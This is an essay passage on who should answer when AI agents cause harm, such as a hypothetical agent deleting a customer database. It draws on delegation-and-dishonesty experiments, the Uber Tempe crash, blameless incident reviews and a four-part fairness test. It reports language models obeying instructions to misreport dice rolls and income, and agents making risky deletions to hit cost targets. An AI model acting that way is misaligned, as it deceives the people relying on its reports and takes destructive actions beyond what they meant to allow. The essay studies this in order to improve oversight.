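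Evidence from outside banking has the same weakness. *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (Business Wire, 2026) describes the survey from Wharton and its partner GBK Collective, in which 58% of organisations with a designated chief AI officer reported strong returns, compared with 24% of those that gave the oversight to an existing executive. These returns are self-reported, and they don't show whether anybody is behaving well. A company that can afford a chief AI officer can probably afford better systems too.

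### Goals that leave the method to the machine

A named owner may also avoid learning how their agents meet targets. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how people use this kind of distance from their agents' methods. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported. The rolls totalled 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes paid 60.

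Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing an example dataset for the program to learn from, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How people gave the report | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | about 75% |
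| Chose example data | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

The first study had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people choose whether to delegate, and the half who delegated behaved much the same way. The dial produced the most cheating because it let people profit from a false report without saying which roll to misreport. The 15% figure depends on a strict definition, since anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as at least partly cheating.

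In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked for no more cheating from machines than from humans. But across this task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents followed roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while language models followed about 60% to 95%.

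Explicit prohibitions helped, but a general reminder about fairness and integrity left three of the four models mostly complying with dishonest instructions in the dice task. The most effective message, which the researchers placed at the end of the user's instructions, told the model that it was not permitted to misreport rolls under any circumstances. These were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The stakes were also only a few cents, and no one was named on a register.

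For the cloud company, the results on how people delegate matter more than those on the models. If the head of infrastructure tells the agents to "cut storage costs by 20%", he can benefit from risky deletions without having asked for any. Naming him as the owner would help only if he also had to answer for the instruction. The company could require him to sign a list of forbidden methods, such as deleting any volume that a customer has used in the past 90 days, along with the goal, and have the storage service enforce the list. Köbis and colleagues didn't test whether people cheat less when they expect to answer for the goal they set, which would be a useful next experiment.

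### When the nearest person takes the blame

The best-known metaphor used by critics of naming an individual comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Much of the discussion concerned the pilots' errors, but Elish also wanted attention paid to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

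Experiments give her idea partial support. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to assign blame for crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both did, people blamed the machine less. So people do blame software, but a person's error seems to distract them from the software's. Such double errors are likely in a company where someone approves whatever an agent proposes, because approving a bad action is also a mistake.

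The most prominent prosecution of this kind followed a death in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car in self-driving mode struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez was the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one.

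The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone, which was streaming a television show, distracted her. Her lawyers disputed that she had been watching the show. The NTSB also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber could review recordings of its drivers but seldom did. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

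Vasquez was only partly a crumple zone. She knew what her job was and could have braked, and an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. But her job made automation bias more likely, and Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed that she wasn't watching. It is still fair to object that prosecutors charged only the person in the car and none of the people who decided how she would work.

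Many technology executives expect something similar to happen to them. Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,001 senior IT decision-makers at large American organisations. Three in four thought IT leadership would be held responsible if an agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer. Nearly a quarter thought they would have to resign or step aside after a serious public incident. Six in ten agreed that IT had never formally approved most of the agents in use at their organisation. Workato, which commissioned the survey, sells software for controlling agents and stands to gain from concern about them. But if the answers are roughly right, many of these executives would be blamed for systems they had no chance to refuse.

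### Learning first, with punishment kept separate

Fear of blame can also stop a company from learning what happened. In the Workato survey, more than a third of respondents said their organisation would try to deal with a serious incident without disclosing it. An engineer who expects to lose her job over a mislabelled volume has the same motive to fix the label and say nothing.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the agents nearly delete a customer's data 20 times for every database they destroy. If engineers report 80% of these near misses, the company gets 16 warnings before the loss. If they report 10%, it gets two. Hospital research supports the idea that some teams report more of their mistakes than others. In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that better-led units recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to discuss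 them. The study was tiny and showed only a correlation, but it is a good reason to distrust a team that never reports a mistake.

Software engineers responded to this problem with the *blameless review*. John Allspaw described the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012, and Google later set it out in its book on running reliable services. After an incident, the people involved reconstruct what each of them saw, what they expected to happen and why their actions seemed reasonable at the time. The reviewers assume that people acted in good faith on the information they had. Findings must identify something to repair, so a review can conclude that "the approval screen didn't show that a customer was using the volume" but not that "the engineer was careless".

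A blameless review can still record who decided what. For example, if reviewers leave out that a manager restarted the agents before anyone had explained an alarm, they can't establish what she knew or why the restart looked safe. Teams are sometimes so polite that they attribute every decision to "the process", which protects managers at least as much as engineers.

Blamelessness doesn't suit all conduct. An engineer who disabled a monitor to meet a deadline and then edited the log shouldn't escape discipline by explaining herself well. Aviation deals with this by separating the search for causes from the assignment of blame. Under international rules, accident investigators look for causes to prevent further accidents, and don't apportion blame or liability. American law bars the NTSB's accident reports from lawsuits for damages, although courts have admitted factual material from its investigators.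 Regulators and prosecutors can bring their own cases. NASA also runs a confidential US reporting scheme for pilots and others who notice a danger. Someone who promptly reports an inadvertent violation can usually avoid a penalty for it, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

The cloud company could copy this arrangement. Engineers would lead a review within a few days, and the company would promise not to use people's voluntary accounts to discipline them. A separate panel would investigate only if there were signs of deliberate harm, concealment or a knowing disregard of a serious risk. It would have different members and gather its own evidence. Both groups could use the system logs, but only the reviewers would see the voluntary accounts.

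The company can keep that promise about its own discipline, but a court could still order it to hand over the review. The customer needs to know what failed and what will change, but it can usually learn both without being told which engineer was on duty.

### A test for a fair assignment

Practitioners interviewed for ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, mostly from software vendors, want a named person to be responsible, but with limits on what that person can be blamed for. "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running," says Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make. Donna Wilczek of Basware, which sells invoicing software, warns that an employee with a long queue of unexplained recommendations will click through them and then take the blame. She wants accountability to follow "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake".

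These positions are compatible if a company names someone only when four conditions hold:

- Information: she knew what mattered to the decision, or could reasonably have found it out.
- Time: she had long enough to use that information.
- Authority: she could refuse the action or stop the system without first winning an argument.
- Protection: she would not suffer for stopping it in good faith, even if the alarm turned out to be false.

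Supporters of naming can accept this test because it still identifies someone whenever a person really had charge of a decision, and critics can accept it because it excludes people who were merely present. The words "could reasonably have found it out" are essential because, without them, a manager could deliberately avoid meeting the test by never asking how his agents save money. The test decides only who should have to answer, so someone who meets all four conditions may still have acted well and been unlucky.

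The result for the lost database depends on what the company had arranged. The table is based on the assumption that the company protects everyone who stops an agent in good faith.

| Person | Information | Time | Authority | What she or he can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who saw only "delete volume 7f3a" and had 30 seconds | No | No | Yes | Very little |
| Engineer who saw that a customer was using the volume, while the software held the command | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approving the deletion |
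| Head of infrastructure, who gave the agents permission to delete | He could have asked | Weeks | Yes | The permission and the goals he set |
| Risk officer, whom he consulted but who had no veto | Yes | Yes | No | The quality of her advice |
| Manager who designed the 30-second approval screen | He could have tested it | Months | Yes | Asking people to approve what they couldn't judge |

If the engineer in the first row fails the test, responsibility moves to the people in the third and fifth rows, who decided in advance what she would know and how much time she would have. They have to pass the test too. If the manager warned that 30 seconds was too short and the finance director refused to pay for more reviewers, the finance director should explain that choice. If the company can't find anyone who passes, it shouldn't let the agents delete storage until somebody does.

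Protection is the hardest of the four conditions to verify because it is the easiest to promise, and every company will say it wants people to speak up. To check, the head of infrastructure could find the last engineer who suspended the agents over a false alarm and read what her manager wrote in her next appraisal.
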